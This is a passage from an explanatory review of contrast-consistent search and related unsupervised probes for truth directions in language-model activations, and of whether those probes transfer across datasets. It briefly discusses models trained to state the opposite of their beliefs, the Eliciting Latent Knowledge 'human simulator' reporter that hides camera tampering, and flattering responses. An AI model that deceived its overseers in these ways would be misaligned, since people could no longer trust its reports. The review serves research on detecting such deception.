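# Do truth directions found by unsupervised coherence objectives transfer across tasks?

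## Truth directions, coherence objectives and what transfer can show

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, turn the text they process into long lists of numbers. A truth direction is a direction in the space of these numbers along which true and false statements separate. Since about 2022, researchers have searched the numbers for a sign of which statements a model represents as true. Some of their methods use no answer key and instead look for answers that fit together, on the theory that true answers must. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known of these methods, contrast-consistent search (CCS). *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced a later one, internal coherence maximization (ICM). Such a method may find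 truth, or it may find something that only correlated with truth in the data at hand. The usual check is transfer, which means applying what the method found on one task to a different task, without refitting, and seeing whether it still separates true from false.

### Activations and probes

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The model's layers then update these vectors in sequence, adding some information from earlier tokens to each token's vector. The vector for a given token at a given layer is called an activation. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers.

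Information in such models flows only from earlier words to later ones. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) gives the example "The earth is round", where the activation over "The" can hold no information about the rest of the sentence, while the activation over "round" can reflect the whole sentence. Researchers therefore usually take the activation at the last word or the closing full stop.

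A probe is a small classifier that takes an activation as its input and returns a verdict, in this case true or false. Most probes are linear. The version that Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use is typical:

p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ))

Here h is the activation and μ is the average activation over the training examples. The probe subtracts μ from h, multiplies each number in the result by the matching weight in the list w, and adds up the products. The function σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Like h, w is a list of 4,096 numbers, so it defines a direction in activation space, the truth direction. Shifting an activation along w raises the probe's probability of "true", while shifting it at right angles to w leaves that probability unchanged.

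A linear probe has no access to the text and no store of facts, so it cannot do much by itself. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested this on statements about animals. Probes fitted to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B separated true statements from false ones perfectly, but on a copy of the model with random weights they scored between 0.50 and 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes therefore picked up something the model learned from training on text, though this result does not show whether it was truth.

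### Why anyone wants answers without labels

The usual way to find w is to train the probe on a few hundred or a few thousand statements labeled true or false. This requires knowing the correct labels, which nobody does in the cases that matter most for safety.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) made this problem widely known in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond. Part of the system predicts what the security camera will show after a given plan is carried out. Suppose a plan tampers with the camera so that it shows a diamond whatever happens in the room. To predict that picture correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering, but a person looking at the prediction would see nothing wrong. Latent knowledge is information of this kind, which a model represents internally whether or not its output expresses it.

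The obvious remedy is to train a "reporter" to answer questions about the room, using scenarios simple enough for people to label. Christiano and colleagues point out that two quite different reporters would do equally well in this training. A "direct translator" puts the predictor's information into human terms, while a "human simulator" gives the answer a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers are identical on every scenario that people understand and differ only where people are fooled.

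Human labels can also fail on much more ordinary tasks. Wen and colleagues took pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which the man had written. Five human annotators were right about 60 percent of the time. A language model given the benchmark's correct answers, known as golden labels, reached about 80 percent, and so did a model given labels from ICM, which used no human answers. When the researchers used the annotators' labels instead, the model did not perform as well as it could.

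Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) note in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that no ground truth exists for what a model knows, as opposed to what people know or think it knows. Labels record the latter. If a model holds a common misconception or has information that its labellers lack, a probe fitted to the labels is trained to predict something other than what the model knows.

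### Coherence as a substitute for labels

A coherence objective is a training or search target that rewards answers for fitting together, without using correct labels. Exactly one of "cats are mammals" and "cats are not mammals" is true, so a feature of the model that tracks truth should mark one as true and the other as false. Burns and colleagues hypothesized that few other features would behave this way. CCS therefore fits a probe to the model's activations so that it gives confident and opposite answers for the two halves of each contrast pair, which are the same question completed once with "Yes" and once with "No". ICM works on labels instead of activations. It searches for a logically consistent set of labels that a pretrained model can easily predict from one another.

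*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers an explanation of how a procedure that is never given a correct answer can produce correct ones. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours, roughly how probable all its answers are together under the model, and treats ICM as one of several methods that optimize it. The probabilities come from pretraining on human text, so on this account the pipeline as a whole is semi-supervised, even though the search is unsupervised.

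Answers can be coherent and still be false. Suppose a man wakes up on a Wednesday convinced that it is Thursday. He says that today is Thursday, that tomorrow is Friday and that yesterday was not Tuesday. All three answers are wrong, but they are consistent with each other, and anyone who heard two of them could predict the third. A coherence objective would therefore give them a perfect score.

Someone who answered every yes-no question truthfully and someone who always gave the opposite answer would score equally well on the CCS objective, because both would give a statement and its denial opposite verdicts. CCS splits statements into two groups, but because of this sign ambiguity, the researcher has to determine by other means which group is true.

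### What transfers, and how far

"Transfer" means something different for CCS and ICM because they produce different things. CCS produces a probe, which a researcher can apply to the activations of any other text. If the same direction separates true from false on the new text, the result is fairly easy to interpret because it concerns a single direction in activation space.

ICM produces labels for particular questions, so the labels themselves cannot be applied to a new task. A model trained on those labels, or given them in its prompt as worked examples, can be. Good performance on the new task is then harder to credit to the labels, because the model also has everything it learned in pretraining. Many of ICM's published scores do not measure performance on a new task. For TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, Wen and colleagues generated labels for 2,560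 training items and then tested on 1,000 other items from the same benchmark.

How much the tasks differ matters as much as what is transferred between them. The smallest change is to another dataset for a similar task, such as from film reviews to product reviews, where the question is still whether the writer was pleased. A larger change alters the type of question or the answer words. For example, a probe fitted on "Positive" and "Negative" is tested on "Yes" and "No", or one fitted on the locations of cities is tested on sums.

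The hardest tests of transfer use cases where the truth differs from common belief or from what the model says. Standard datasets contain few such cases. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) deliberately used simple, uncontroversial statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", and they acknowledge that these cannot distinguish truth from "commonly believed". In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) built 13 models whose verified beliefs are the opposite of what they say. Two activation probes that had shown useful signal on models only prompted to lie performed much worse on these 13. Neither probe was a coherence method, but the result suggests that this kind of transfer is much harder.

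### Reading the scores

Accuracy is the share of statements that a probe classifies correctly. If half the statements in a dataset are true and half are false, guessing gives an accuracy of about 50 percent. Accuracy depends on the probe's threshold, the score above which it classifies a statement as true. If a change of topic raises every score, the probe may classify every statement as true and fall to 50 percent accuracy, even though each true statement still scores higher than each false one.

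AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this problem. It measures the chance that a randomly chosen true item scores above a randomly chosen false one, and it doesn't depend on a threshold. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. A value near 0 also means nearly perfect separation, but with false items scoring above true ones. Poulis and colleagues found this in Llama-3.1-8B. Probes fitted on statements about cities were already close to perfect at layer 4. But when "not" was inserted into the same statements, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, because they scored false negated statements above true ones. Probes from the middle layers worked well on both kinds of statement.

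Because of the sign ambiguity in CCS, Burns and colleagues scored each test set under both possible readings of the two groups and kept the higher accuracy. No result can therefore fall below 50 percent, and a probe that was wrong on 95 percent of a new dataset would be scored as 95 percent accurate. The rule also raises the average score for random guessing to about 52 percent on a balanced test set of 400 questions. This is a reasonable way to test whether a direction separates the two classes, but it can't show whether "true" still points the same way on the new dataset.

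A score should also be compared with a supervised baseline, which is the same kind of probe or model trained with correct labels. In the original experiments, CCS averaged 71.2 percent accuracy over ten datasets, compared with 67.2 percent for asking the models directly (with an adjustment for their bias towards one answer) and 83.7 percent for a probe trained with labels. The activations therefore held a good deal of information that CCS did not recover. Two supervised baselines are useful for transfer. A probe trained with labels on the new task shows how much information was available. A probe trained with labels on the old task, then applied to the new task in the same way as the unsupervised probe, shows how much of any loss comes from the change of task and how much from the lack of labels.

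There should also be a floor for comparison. For this, Farquhar and colleagues use a probe with random weights. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trains a classifier on only the wording of the statements, without a language model, and transfers it between datasets in the same way as the probe.

### From transfer to truth

The case for treating transfer as evidence of a truth direction is that a probe can exploit quirks of one dataset that are unlikely to help it on another. For example, "Yes" may be the right answer more often than "No", or certain words may appear mostly in false statements. These quirks have no reason to recur in a dataset that other people assembled on another subject, but the distinction between true and false applies in both. Burns and colleagues similarly argue that success across unrelated tasks and different answer words rules out dataset-specific explanations.

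Garg's wording-only classifier was 99 percent accurate on statements of the form "x is larger than y", presumably because high numbers in first place tend to make such a statement true. The same rule got every "x is smaller than y" statement wrong. When Garg trained the classifier on both sets together and tested it on Spanish vocabulary ("The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'"), its accuracy was 49 percent, about chance. Marks and Tegmark's label-trained probes had reached 97 percent on the same transfer, which wording cannot explain.

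Failed transfer can be as informative as successful transfer. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on labelled statements from several subjects, then tested them on scientific facts, a subject left out of the training. The probes classified 81 to 83 percent of these statements correctly, but only 37 to 41 percent of negated versions of such facts. They concluded that the probes had probably learned a different feature that correlated with truth only in affirmative sentences. Because of results like these, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) prioritizes performance outside the training data over performance within it.

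The argument has a limit, because quirks are not the only features that can be mistaken for truth. Marks and Tegmark describe features that correlate with truth on one dataset and anti-correlate with it on another, which a transfer test can detect, and features that correlate with truth on both, which it can't. Text probability can be either kind, depending on the datasets. The probability that a large Llama model assigned to a statement had a correlation with its truth of 0.85 for statements about cities and 0.95 for Spanish vocabulary, so a probe for probable text would transfer easily between the two. For the negated versions the correlations were −0.63 and −0.89, since "France" is a very likely continuation of "The city of Paris is not in" but makes the statement false. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on probable and improbable text that stated no facts. These probes were accurate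 on the Spanish vocabulary but worse than chance on datasets where probable statements tended to be false.

| What the probe found | It transfers | It does not transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | The model represents truth along the same direction in both tasks | The model does not work out the truth of the new items, or represents it at another layer or along another direction |
| An impostor | The impostor goes along with truth in both datasets, as probable text does for cities and Spanish vocabulary | The impostor loses its link with truth or reverses it, as probable text does for negated statements |

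An experiment can show whether a probe transfers, which is only indirect evidence that it found a truth direction. A successful transfer multiplies the odds that the probe found truth rather than a rival feature by the probability that a truth direction would transfer, divided by the probability that the rival would. Suppose, using invented figures, that a truth direction would transfer 90 percent of the time. If the rival is a dataset quirk that would transfer 5 percent of the time, success multiplies the odds by 18. If the rival is a shared feature that would transfer 85 percent of the time, success multiplies them by only about 1.06. A second dataset is therefore most useful when researchers choose it because a particular rival should fail to transfer there.

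Some features are hard to distinguish from truth by choosing different datasets. A direction that tracked what an informed person would say, like the human simulator described by Christiano and colleagues, would match truth on every dataset whose answers informed people know. Those are also the datasets on which researchers can score a transfer test.

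## How contrast-consistent search finds a direction

Contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues published in December 2022, fits a linear probe on questions that each have two possible answers. The language model's weights stay fixed.

### Building and centring the pairs

The researcher first turns each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The answer words can vary with the task, and for film reviews Burns and colleagues ended one copy of the prompt with "positive" and the other with "negative". The model processes both texts, and the researcher records one activation from each, usually the one for the last token in the last layer.

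The two activations differ in two obvious ways: one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true and the other false. We want the probe to detect only the second difference, but the first would satisfy a coherence objective just as well. A probe that gave every "Yes" text a probability of 1 and every "No" text a probability of 0 would be perfectly confident and consistent, but its output would not depend on whether the text was true.

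CCS therefore subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same separately for the "No" texts. For example, suppose that along one direction, ending in "Yes" adds 5 and ending in "No" subtracts 5, while being true adds 1 and being false subtracts 1. True "Yes" texts are then at 6 and false ones at 4, while true "No" texts are at −4 and false ones at −6. If half of each group is true, the averages are 5 and −5. Subtracting each group's average puts every true text at 1 and every false one at −1, whichever word it ends in.

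Burns and colleagues computed these averages separately for each prompt wording and, in their transfer tests, for each dataset. When they moved a probe to a new dataset, they kept its weights but centred the activations using the new dataset's averages. They also rescaled the activations, but thought this was less essential than centring.

The subtraction works this cleanly only if "Yes" and "No" are right equally often. If "Yes" is right 90 percent of the time in the example above, the averages move to 5.8 and −5.8, and a typical pair, with a true "Yes" and a false "No", ends up at 0.2 and −0.2. The subtraction has then removed most of the truth signal along with the answer word, and other directions can look better. Burns and colleagues used balanced datasets, but balancing a dataset normally requires the labels that the method is supposed to do without. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs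 the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* raises this objection and reports experiments in which imbalance in the training data harmed the method.

### The loss

The probe has the same form as the supervised probe described earlier, p(true) = σ(w · h + b), where h is now the centred activation and b is a constant that shifts all the scores up or down. Write p⁺ for its verdict on the "Yes" half of a pair and p⁻ for its verdict on the "No" half. The loss for that pair, which CCS tries to make small, is

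loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is the consistency loss. It is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second is the confidence loss, which is zero when the smaller of the two probabilities is 0. Five pairs of verdicts show how they work together:

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
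|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

A probe could minimize the consistency loss alone by giving 0.5 to everything, or the confidence loss alone by giving 0 to everything, which would mean calling both a statement and its negation false. Neither shortcut minimizes the sum of the two losses.

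It does not remove the sign ambiguity. In the first two rows, swapping the verdicts changes the answer from "Yes" to "No" but leaves the loss at 0.05. A probe can also have a low loss without tracking truth. Farquhar and colleagues proved that for any yes-or-no feature of the questions, some probe corresponding to that feature has the lowest possible loss.

They also fixed an asymmetry in the confidence loss. The original rewards probabilities near 0 but not probabilities near 1, so a pair at (0.1, 0.1) has a total loss of 0.65 while a pair at (0.9, 0.9) has 1.45. A probe that had to give every text the same probability would do best at 0.4, and there is no good reason to favor that value. Their version takes the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ before squaring, which treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike. Reversing the signs of w and b turns every p into 1 − p, and under the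 repaired loss the reversed probe has the same loss as the original.

The computer finds w and b by starting from a random direction and adjusting it in small steps that lower the average loss over all pairs. Burns and colleagues did this ten times per dataset, with 1,000 rounds of adjustment each time, and kept the run with the lowest loss, a choice that also needs no labels.

For a new question, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which both estimate the probability that the answer is "Yes". If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the average is (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85, so CCS predicts "Yes". Swapping the two values gives an average of 0.15, so it predicts "No".

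### Deciding which group is true

That last step assumes that a high score means "true", but the loss doesn't determine this. Burns and colleagues used the benchmark's labels to decide it in their experiments, but they also proposed a method that uses conjunctions instead of labels. Suppose the probe puts "Paris is in France" in group A and "Rome is in Spain" in group B. If one group contains the true statements and the other the false ones, exactly one of these sentences is true, so "Paris is in France and Rome is in Spain" must be false. The group the probe puts this combined sentence in is therefore the false one. Joining the sentences with "or" gives a true statement, which provides a second check.

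Burns and colleagues described this only as possible in principle. Bashkansky et al. (2023), in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, then used conjunctive logic to make CCS fully unsupervised. Their method depends on the model computing the truth of compound sentences, and it assumes that the probe has already found truth. If the probe had instead separated cheerful sentences from gloomy ones, the compound sentence would still fall into one of the two groups, and the researcher would label that group "false".

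### Accuracy on the task it was fitted to

The first experiments covered six models and ten datasets, including film and product reviews, news topics, story endings and questions about a passage. Burns and colleagues took 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest), fitted the probe on 60 percent of them and tested it on the rest. The averages exclude one model, T0, because it had been trained on nine of the ten datasets.

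On average, CCS was four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers, which the researchers had calibrated so that each answer came up half the time. Much of that lead came from T5, where CCS scored 71.5 percent and the calibrated answers 58.8. Without T5, the average lead would have been just under two points. With RoBERTa, CCS was about two points worse than the calibrated answers. CCS's accuracy also varied less with the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points compared with 6.1 for the calibrated answers.

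One small experiment suggests that CCS did more than recover the answer a model was about to output. Burns and colleagues used a version of the model DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words, and put the label in the middle of the prompt so that the output at the end contained little information about it. On product reviews, CCS was 93.7 percent accurate, compared with 71.6 percent for the output.

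GPT-J was the only one of the six models built like today's chatbots, which generate text one token at a time from left to right. CCS reached 61.7 percent on it, against 78.1 percent for the supervised baseline, and Bashkansky et al. examined, among other things, the weak results on such models. CCS did better on some datasets with Llama-2-7b, a left-to-right model from Meta. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) reports averages of 99 percent on statements about the locations of cities and 93 percent on product reviews, but CCS stayed below 60 percent on two other datasets.

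### How much the loss contributes

The loss does not seem to be what produced these results, which makes them weaker evidence for the theory behind CCS. Burns and colleagues tested a simpler method without the loss. For each pair, they subtracted the centred "No" activation from the centred "Yes" activation, which largely cancels whatever the two texts share, such as the content of a film review. The remaining difference should point one way when "Yes" is true and the opposite way when "No" is true. They then used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which these differences vary most, and split them by whether they fell above or below zero along it.

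This method averaged 69.2 percent accuracy in the paper's main comparison and 70.1 percent in an appendix table, while CCS averaged 71.2 percent in both. A variant that looked for a direction along which the differences form two tight clusters reached 69.8 percent in the main comparison. In 2023 Scott Emmons, whose argument Farquhar and colleagues cite, pointed out that these simple methods are 97 to 98 percent as accurate as CCS. He concluded that most of CCS's accuracy comes from the contrast pairs and that the new loss adds little.

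Raw accuracy makes the simple methods look somewhat closer to CCS than they are, because guessing already scores 50 percent. PCA's improvement over chance was about nine tenths of CCS's. PCA also did much worse than CCS on T0, at 58.9 percent against 77.6, but the averages exclude that model. Still, these experiments support Emmons's main point that most of the accuracy can be obtained by building the pairs, centring them and finding the direction in which they varied most.

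Farquhar and colleagues then checked whether the two methods give the same answers. Two methods that are each right 80 percent of the time, with unrelated errors, would agree on 68 percent of questions (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). In every case they examined, CCS and PCA agreed more often than this kind of calculation predicts, which they took as support for Emmons. This evidence is weaker than it may look, because some questions are hard for the model itself, and two quite different probes would both tend to get those wrong, which raises agreement above the level for unrelated errors. Stronger support comes from their observation that PCA performed well on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, and varied less than CCS from one random start to the next.

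PCA on contrast pairs partly rewards consistency, although they describe it as ignoring consistency entirely. The variance of a difference between two quantities equals the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance, which measures how much they rise and fall together. A direction therefore does well under PCA if each half of the pairs varies widely along it, much as the confidence loss rewards, and if the two halves move in opposite directions, as the consistency loss rewards. Because PCA includes this rough version of the CCS objective, its success does not show that consistency is irrelevant.

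Schouten and Bloem separated the two ingredients by removing one term of the loss at a time. On the city statements, full CCS averaged 99 percent over 30 random starts. With only the confidence loss it still averaged 98 percent, but with only the consistency loss it fell to 70. Product reviews showed the same pattern, with 93, 94 and 67 percent. (Their probe had no constant b, so on centred activations it could not take the shortcut of calling everything false.)

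The confidence loss was originally added to stop the probe from outputting 0.5 for every input. If that were all it did, another way of preventing this output should work as well. Schouten and Bloem tried fixing the length of w to keep it from shrinking to zero, and removing directions along which the training data did not vary. Neither made up for the absence of the confidence loss, and with both in place the score on cities was 67 percent.

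If the length of w is fixed, a probability can get close to 0 or 1 only if the activation lies far out along w. The confidence loss therefore pushes the probe towards directions along which the activations vary widely. The consistency loss alone is too easy to satisfy, because along a direction where the activations vary little, every probability is close to 0.5 and every pair adds up to about 1, whether or not the direction means anything.

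High variance alone does not identify the truth direction either. In Schouten and Bloem's experiments on Llama-2-7b, the difference between PCA and CCS depended on which token the activations came from. At the answer word, PCA on the pair differences was 99 percent accurate for cities and 94 percent for product reviews. At the full stop after it, PCA fell to 51 and 53 percent, while the median CCS run scored 98 and 93. The second-largest component of the differences still gave 97 and 92 percent there. Something other than truth varied more at that position, but CCS could still find the truth direction. Emmons's conclusion therefore fits the 2022 experiments better than it fits contrast pairs in general.

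### An exact solution and its list of directions

A useful direction needs both opposition and spread, so it makes sense to measure one relative to the other. In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023), Fry, Fallows and colleagues proposed a different loss, built from the midpoint of each pair and the displacement between its halves. At one setting it produced nearly the same probe weights as CCS, and at another it seemed slightly more accurate. Schouten and Bloem later found a version that can be solved exactly.

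Take a direction w, and let a and b be the positions of a pair's two centred activations along it. If the halves are opposites, their sum a + b is close to zero even though a and b are both large. One way to measure this is to compare the square of the sum with the squares of the parts:

(a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab

The best direction makes the sum of 2ab over all pairs as negative as possible. A pair with a = 2 and b = −2 contributes −8, while a pair with a = 2 and b = 2 contributes +8 because the halves agree. A pair with a = 0.1 and b = −0.1 contributes only −0.02, so a direction gains almost nothing from being consistent when the two values are close together.

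Finding this direction is an eigenvalue problem, a standard calculation in linear algebra. It needs no random start, and it returns a set of perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the pairs oppose each other along it. The sign ambiguity remains, because reversing w changes the signs of both a and b and leaves their product unchanged.

The exact method matched CCS's accuracy almost perfectly where CCS was stable, and scored between CCS's best and worst runs where it was unstable. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy ranged from 49 to 90 percent across 30 CCS runs that differed only in their random start, and the exact method scored 82 percent. Keeping the run with the lowest loss, as Burns and colleagues did, would hide this spread but would not guarantee that the chosen run was accurate.

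The eigenvalues suggest why CCS's accuracy varied between runs on some datasets. For product reviews, where CCS gave the same accuracy every time, the first eigenvalue was much larger than the rest, so the pairs differed in one main way. For SNLI, the eigenvalues were much more even. Several directions met the objective about equally well, and the random start determined which one CCS found. Schouten and Bloem also found, across their datasets, that CCS was unreliable where the pairs failed to isolate a single contrast.

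They looked more closely at COPA, a test of common-sense reasoning in which the model must choose the more plausible cause or effect of an event. The strongest direction there was 53 percent accurate, barely better than guessing. When they read the examples that scored highest and lowest on it, they saw that it followed sentiment. For instance, after "The host served dinner to his guests", the option in which the guests went hungry scored 3.2 and the one in which they were gracious scored −2.3. When one option is a bad outcome and the other a good one, a sentiment direction gives them opposite scores, just as a truth direction would.

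The second direction on the list predicted the right answer 70 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for the best of the 30 CCS runs. The model represented something close to the truth about these questions, but less prominently than it represented their mood. Schouten and Bloem could tell which direction was which because COPA comes with correct answers.

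## Training on one dataset and testing on another

Burns and colleagues tested transfer as well as accuracy on their ten datasets. They fitted a CCS probe on each dataset and applied it, with its weights unchanged, to each of the others.

### The original test on ten datasets

Eight of the datasets form four pairs of similar tasks: judging whether a review is positive, naming the topic of a text, deciding whether one text supports or answers another, and choosing the more plausible continuation of a story or event. The other two cover yes-or-no questions about a passage and questions about practical common sense. A probe trained on one dataset could therefore be tested on a very similar task or on a quite different one with different answer words.

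On most of the datasets, a probe fitted on another dataset was about as accurate as one fitted on the test dataset itself. Probes fitted on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8 percent, compared with 71.2 percent without transfer. This 0.6-point difference is better read as no loss than as a gain, because Burns and colleagues say the standard error of such averages could be as high as 0.8 points. The choice of training data often mattered little. For example, probes fitted on film reviews and on encyclopedia topics were similarly accurate. Burns and colleagues suggest that reviews work well as training data because they are easy to classify, and the activations for right and wrong answers differ more on easy tasks.

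They also fitted a single probe on all ten datasets at once, which should have lowered accuracy if each dataset needed its own direction. The table gives each model's average accuracy in percent, alongside that of a supervised baseline fitted separately on each dataset.

| Model | One CCS probe per dataset | One CCS probe for all ten | Supervised baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 62.1 | 60.1 | 79.8 |
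| DeBERTa | 78.5 | 77.1 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 61.7 | 62.1 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 71.5 | 72.7 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 82.1 | 84.8 | 89.8 |
| T0 | 77.6 | 84.8 | 90.5 |

Without T0, the shared probe averaged 71.5 percent, hardly different from the separate probes' average. This is strong evidence that one direction can work about as well across all ten tasks as a separate direction for each. The comparison is not quite a test of transfer, because the shared probe was trained on unlabelled examples from every dataset it was tested on.

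Averages like these can hide failures. Matching the score without transfer also means little where CCS already does poorly without transfer. On GPT-J, for example, a transferred probe could match that score and still carry very little information about the answers.

The choice of models also matters. Burns and colleagues' main demonstration of transfer used UnifiedQA, T0 and DeBERTa, which had all been trained on labelled tasks after learning to predict text. UnifiedQA was trained to answer questions in many formats, T0 was trained on nine of these ten datasets, and DeBERTa was trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another. This training could itself give a model a common representation of "the right answer to this exercise". It can't be the whole explanation, because CCS did badly on RoBERTa, which had the same extra training as DeBERTa. But results were weak on GPT-J, which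 was trained only to predict text and is therefore the better guide to what pretraining alone provides.

Some of the tasks also have more similar prompts than their subjects suggest. The prompts for both topic datasets, and some of those for the two continuation datasets, list two numbered options and end in "choice 1" or "choice 2". The answer words therefore stay the same when a probe is trained on one dataset's prompts in this format and tested on another's.

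### Random probes and twenty good directions

*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, March 2023) repeated parts of this work on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using a modified version of the original code. Roger warned that the public releases of that code contained major bugs. For each model, Roger kept only the datasets on which a supervised probe was at least 90 percent accurate. This removes cases in which the model doesn't represent the answer in a form a linear probe can read, but the datasets that remain are also the easier ones.

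On these, a single CCS probe for all datasets was about as accurate as a separate probe for each, which confirms the original finding. Roger concluded that CCS must be finding some property the datasets share, rather than just picking up a different quirk in each.

Roger also measured the accuracy of untrained probes with random weights, which Burns and colleagues had not done. These probes averaged 75 percent on some of the easy datasets, partly because of the rule of keeping the better of the two signs. The rest of the accuracy must come from the activations. If the two halves of a pair differ mainly in which one is right, a random direction will usually pick up a little of that difference, which may be enough to tell them apart.

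A transferred probe that scores 75 percent on such a dataset therefore does no better than an untrained one. Burns replied that CCS still did much better, since going from 75 to 95 percent cuts the errors to a fifth. He also doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets. Both points seem right to me for UnifiedQA, but they don't provide a proper baseline for the ten-dataset average of 71.8 percent, because that average mixes easy datasets with hard ones.

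Roger then asked whether the direction that CCS finds is the only good one. Roger fitted a probe, then a second at right angles to it so that it could not use the same direction, then a third at right angles to both, and so on up to twenty. Accuracy barely fell. On UnifiedQA, the shared probe was 92 percent accurate and the second probe 91 percent. Burns answered that the original paper never claimed a unique direction, and that twenty directions would count as one for practical purposes if they sorted statements into the same two groups.

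Another of Roger's experiments supports that answer, at least for the datasets tested. Roger took the difference between the average activations of true and false texts and removed that direction from the activations. The accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50 percent. All the information that a linear probe could use depended on this one direction, even though twenty mutually orthogonal probes could each use it.

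Two probes at right angles to each other can both distinguish true statements from false ones. Suppose that true statements lie one unit east of false ones on a map. A probe that points northeast and a probe that points southeast would both detect the shift. Both would fail if we flattened the map so that east and west no longer differed.

The two probes are interchangeable on this dataset but may not be on the next. Suppose that true statements there lie one unit east and two units south of false ones, because another feature happens to correlate with truth. The southeast probe still works, but the northeast probe labels true statements as false and false ones as true. We can't tell from good accuracy on familiar datasets which of the twenty directions would still work after such a change.

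CCS does not fix the length or exact direction of w, nor does it ensure that a probe is consistent on new questions. Roger found that the loss on new questions was sometimes above 0.2, the loss of a probe that answers 0.4 to everything. The probes often gave the same verdict to the "Yes" and "No" versions of a question, but they still classified well because they tended to be more confident when they were right. Burns considered the gap between training and test questions less important for an unsupervised method, since one can always fit the probe on the new questions. That is a fair defence of CCS as a tool, but a probe that needs refitting for each new task offers no evidence of a direction common to all of them.

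When Roger added "That's right!" or a request for a mark after the answer, CCS became much less accurate at the last layer of GPT-J, but supervised probes did not. CCS did better eight layers earlier. Roger suggested that information about the answer may fade by the last layer, which mainly serves to predict the next word, when that word no longer depends on the answer.

### Comparisons with labelled probes

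*How well do truth probes generalise?* (2024) compares CCS with seven other ways of fitting a probe, four of which use labels. It applies each method to 18 datasets at 10 layers of Llama-2-13b-chat, 1,440 probes in all, and tests each probe on every dataset. The datasets come from three earlier projects, including those of Burns and colleagues and of Marks and Tegmark.

The measure was "recovered accuracy", a probe's accuracy on a dataset divided by the accuracy of the best probe fitted on that dataset. From layer 13 upwards, 36 percent of the probes had a recovered accuracy above 80 percent. The best probe averaged 92.8 percent. It used labels, and its direction was the difference between the average activations for true and false examples on encyclopedia topics. Supervised methods seemed to do better overall than unsupervised ones, although most methods performed similarly.

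Recovered accuracy makes probes look better than they are on hard datasets. Guessing recovers about half of the best probe's accuracy when that probe is 99 percent accurate, but 80 percent of it when the best probe is only 62.5 percent accurate. A reader raised a similar concern, and the author replied that the best accuracies looked sensible but did not list them. The 36 percent figure is therefore hard to interpret on its own.

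When the author grouped the datasets by how well probes transferred between them, the groups matched the three projects the datasets came from. Each project had its own prompt style. One, for instance, ended every prompt with a phrase about how plausible the answer was. The subject matter varied widely within each project, so transfer should not have followed project boundaries if the probes tracked only truth. Some of what the probes transferred was probably tied to the prompt format.

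The author also used TruthfulQA to check whether the probes tracked truth or just likely text. The author found that 94.6 percent of the probes with over 80 percent recovered accuracy captured more than likelihood. A reader later objected that some of the benchmark's answers are contestable or out of date, and the author agreed that the check might not separate truth from what people believe.

In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) fitted probes to short factual statements and their negations from all topics but one, then tested them on the omitted topic. CCS averaged 84.8 percent accuracy, compared with 94.6 percent for logistic regression, the standard supervised probe, and 92.2 percent for a probe based on the difference between average activations for true and false statements. CCS transferred to new topics well above chance, but the lack of labels lowered its accuracy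 by about ten points. It was also much less stable, with a spread of ±6.4 points compared with ±0.7 for logistic regression.

### When there is nothing to transfer

CCS did far worse in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* by Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), where the task was to choose which of two responses better follows an instruction. They built 69 pairs of training and test datasets for LLaMA-30B and selected 15 hard ones as a benchmark. Some of the 69 change the subject drastically, such as from cooking to mathematics. Others test for a particular mistake, such as preferring a response that flatters the user. To apply CCS, they made two copies of each response, added a question to both about whether the response followed the instruction, and answered "Yes" in one copy and "No" in the other.

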